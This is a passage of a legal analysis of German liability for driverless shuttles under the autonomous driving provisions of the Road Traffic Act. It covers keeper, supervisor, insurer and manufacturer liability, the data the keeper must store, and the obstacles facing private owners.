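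The stationary shuttle still counts as in operation because it is standing in traffic. The passenger can therefore claim the full €20,000 from either vehicle's insurer. The car's driver will receive less, because German courts usually assume that a driver who hits the vehicle in front was driving too fast, too close or without paying attention. If the court puts a quarter of the responsibility on the shuttle's side, the driver receives €10,000 from the shuttle's insurer. The two insurers divide the passenger's claim in the same proportion, so the shuttle's insurer bears €5,000 of it.

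The supervisor is liable only if the delay was culpable and contributed to the accident. If the car had arrived ten seconds after the stop, even an attentive supervisor could not have prevented the accident. After four minutes, the shuttle might already have moved away if the supervisor had released it promptly. If understaffing caused the delay, the victim can also bring a fault-based claim against the keeper, to which the StVG limits do not apply.

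The shuttle's insurer may be able to recover money from the manufacturer if the vehicle stopped in a needlessly dangerous place. For example, if it could have reached a lay-by 50 metres further on, stopping where it did may point to a defect.

The keeper might also argue that the accident was unavoidable. Against another motorist, this defence requires proof that even an ideal driver could not have prevented the accident, and it fails if the vehicle's equipment broke down. The keeper therefore cannot rely on it if the shuttle stopped because of a broken sensor. If the shuttle stopped behind a van, a court would first have to decide what "ideal driver" means for a vehicle that has no driver, a question Schwartz examines in detail.

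### A fault the vehicle does not notice

Suppose the shuttle with the bent sensor bracket leaves the depot and hits a cyclist, having detected no fault and sent no request.

The supervisor is normally not liable, because nobody in the control room has to watch the vehicle constantly. This changes if the supervisor ignored a passenger's earlier call about the vehicle's strange driving.

The keeper is strictly liable, and the insurer pays the cyclist. The cyclist could also sue the manufacturer, since the vehicle should have monitored its own sensors. The manufacturer will point out that the keeper's staff bent the bracket and then missed it in the daily check. If they skipped the check, the keeper is also at fault and the insurer will recover less from the manufacturer, so the keeper should record every check.

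According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, insurers' claims to recover such payments often fail because insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the system's data. The new product liability law should help insurers as well as victims, because an insurer that has paid can take over the victim's claim and benefit from the easier proof. Lawyers expect the cost of accidents to shift gradually from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers, which could make vehicles more expensive and insurance cheaper. However, if nobody could have discovered the defect, the keeper's insurer still bears the cost.

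### What the stored data show

Section 1g requires the keeper to store data that help to settle such disputes. The Bundesregierung's bill lists 13 items, including releases, outside commands, the vehicle's speed, lights, position and acceleration, the software version, the weather and the quality of the radio link. The list does not include when the vehicle sent its request.

This omission matters most when an answer is late. Suppose the data show that the shuttle stopped and switched on its hazard lights at 14:02:10 and received a release 4 minutes and 20 seconds later, at 14:06:30. If the shuttle sent the request at once, the supervisor was slow. If a software error delayed the request until 14:06, the supervisor answered within 30 seconds and the manufacturer is more likely to be at fault.

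Other records may settle the question. The latency and bandwidth data show whether the network was working, the system monitoring data may contain the request if the manufacturer chose to log it, and the control room's software may record when the alert appeared on the screen. Neither of the last two records is certain to exist, so the AFGBV should require a record of when the vehicle sent the request and when it reached the supervisor.

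The keeper has to store the data only on certain occasions, such as when the supervisor intervenes or when there is an accident, a near accident or a disruption. The government also counted having to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle as a conflict that triggers storage. The data for a shuttle waiting behind a van should therefore exist even if the supervisor never answers its request and so never intervenes.

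The KBA and the state authority can demand the data and the name of the supervisor. They may keep both for up to three years after the vehicle leaves service, by which time the government expected all claims to be settled. Insurers' access is less clear, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste warn that this uncertainty, together with data protection law, may delay payments.

### Whether the keeper answers for a hired supervisor

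A keeper may hire somebody to do the supervising, but the German federal government wrote that the keeper must then, as a rule, answer for that person's fault. The argument for this is that section 1f assigns supervision to the keeper, who profits from the service and decides how many people to employ. A keeper who could escape responsibility by hiring somebody would have an incentive to hire cheaply.

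The argument against it comes from general tort law. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability for an employee's wrongful act by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. Section 278 imposes full responsibility for a helper's fault, but it normally requires an existing legal relationship with the victim, which a passenger with a ticket has and a cyclist on the street does not. The government's remark is in the memorandum, and the text of section 1f does not expressly override these rules.

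The government's view fits the purpose of the Act better, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise. The dispute has little effect on ordinary accidents, since the keeper is strictly liable anyway. It matters when the damage exceeds the StVG liability limits, for example if a released manoeuvre causes a shuttle to hit a crowded coach. The legislature could settle the dispute by adding one sentence to section 1f.

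### The supervisor's personal risk

The supervisor must be a natural person, so an employee can be sued or prosecuted for a decision made in under a minute, based on images the vehicle selected. A supervisor who negligently approves a fatal manoeuvre could face prosecution for negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. Insurance does not cover criminal penalties. The Act also allows fines for breaches of the ordinance. These risks could make the job hard to fill, and supervisors might refuse safe manoeuvres out of fear.

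Bus drivers already carry criminal risks comparable to the supervisor's and have less time to decide. Compulsory insurance reduces the supervisor's financial risk because it covers negligence. German labour law also limits what an employer can recover from an employee. The employee pays nothing for slight negligence, shares the damage with the employer for ordinary negligence, and usually has to pay most or all of it for gross negligence or intent.

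The financial protection seems adequate if the keeper buys enough insurance. The supervisor's criminal risk is harder to justify when poor staffing caused the mistake. A prosecutor can easily identify the supervisor who pressed the button, but may find it harder to prove that a manager's shift plan made the mistake likely. Bitkom's proposal to let a company act as supervisor would put more responsibility on the organisation, but it should not protect an employee who knowingly releases a dangerous manoeuvre. Keepers can reduce the problem now by recording how many requests each supervisor was handling when they made a decision.

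### Private owners

The duties effectively exclude private owners, as the government expected and as Kleemann and Arzt concluded from the text. An owner would need an approved operating area, daily checks and a qualified supervisor for every trip.

A keeper does not have to carry out all these duties personally. A service company could supervise and maintain thousands of private cars. If a supervisor costs €60 an hour and looks after 25 cars, supervision costs €2.40 per hour of driving, or €600 a year for an owner who uses the car for 250 hours. The daily check is a bigger obstacle. If it takes a technician 15 minutes at the same hourly rate, it costs €3,750 for 250 days of use. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a vehicle able to do most of the check itself would help private owners more than a cheaper control room.

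Safety is also a good reason to start with companies. A fleet operator has trained staff and loses money when its vehicles stand still, whereas a private owner might drive for months with a dirty sensor. The Act leaves open the possibility of private use later. Section 1h lets manufacturers sell cars with a dormant autonomous function, and the Bundesregierung gave automated valet parking as an example. The KBA can later allow the function to be activated, for instance through a software update.

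The keeper is usually the person who controls the car's use and pays its running costs. In a long lease that is the customer, so leasing alone would not solve the problem. Parliament could instead allow a licensed company to take over the keeper's duties and liability for a privately used car. The owner would pay a monthly fee, and an accident victim could still claim from a solvent, insured company.
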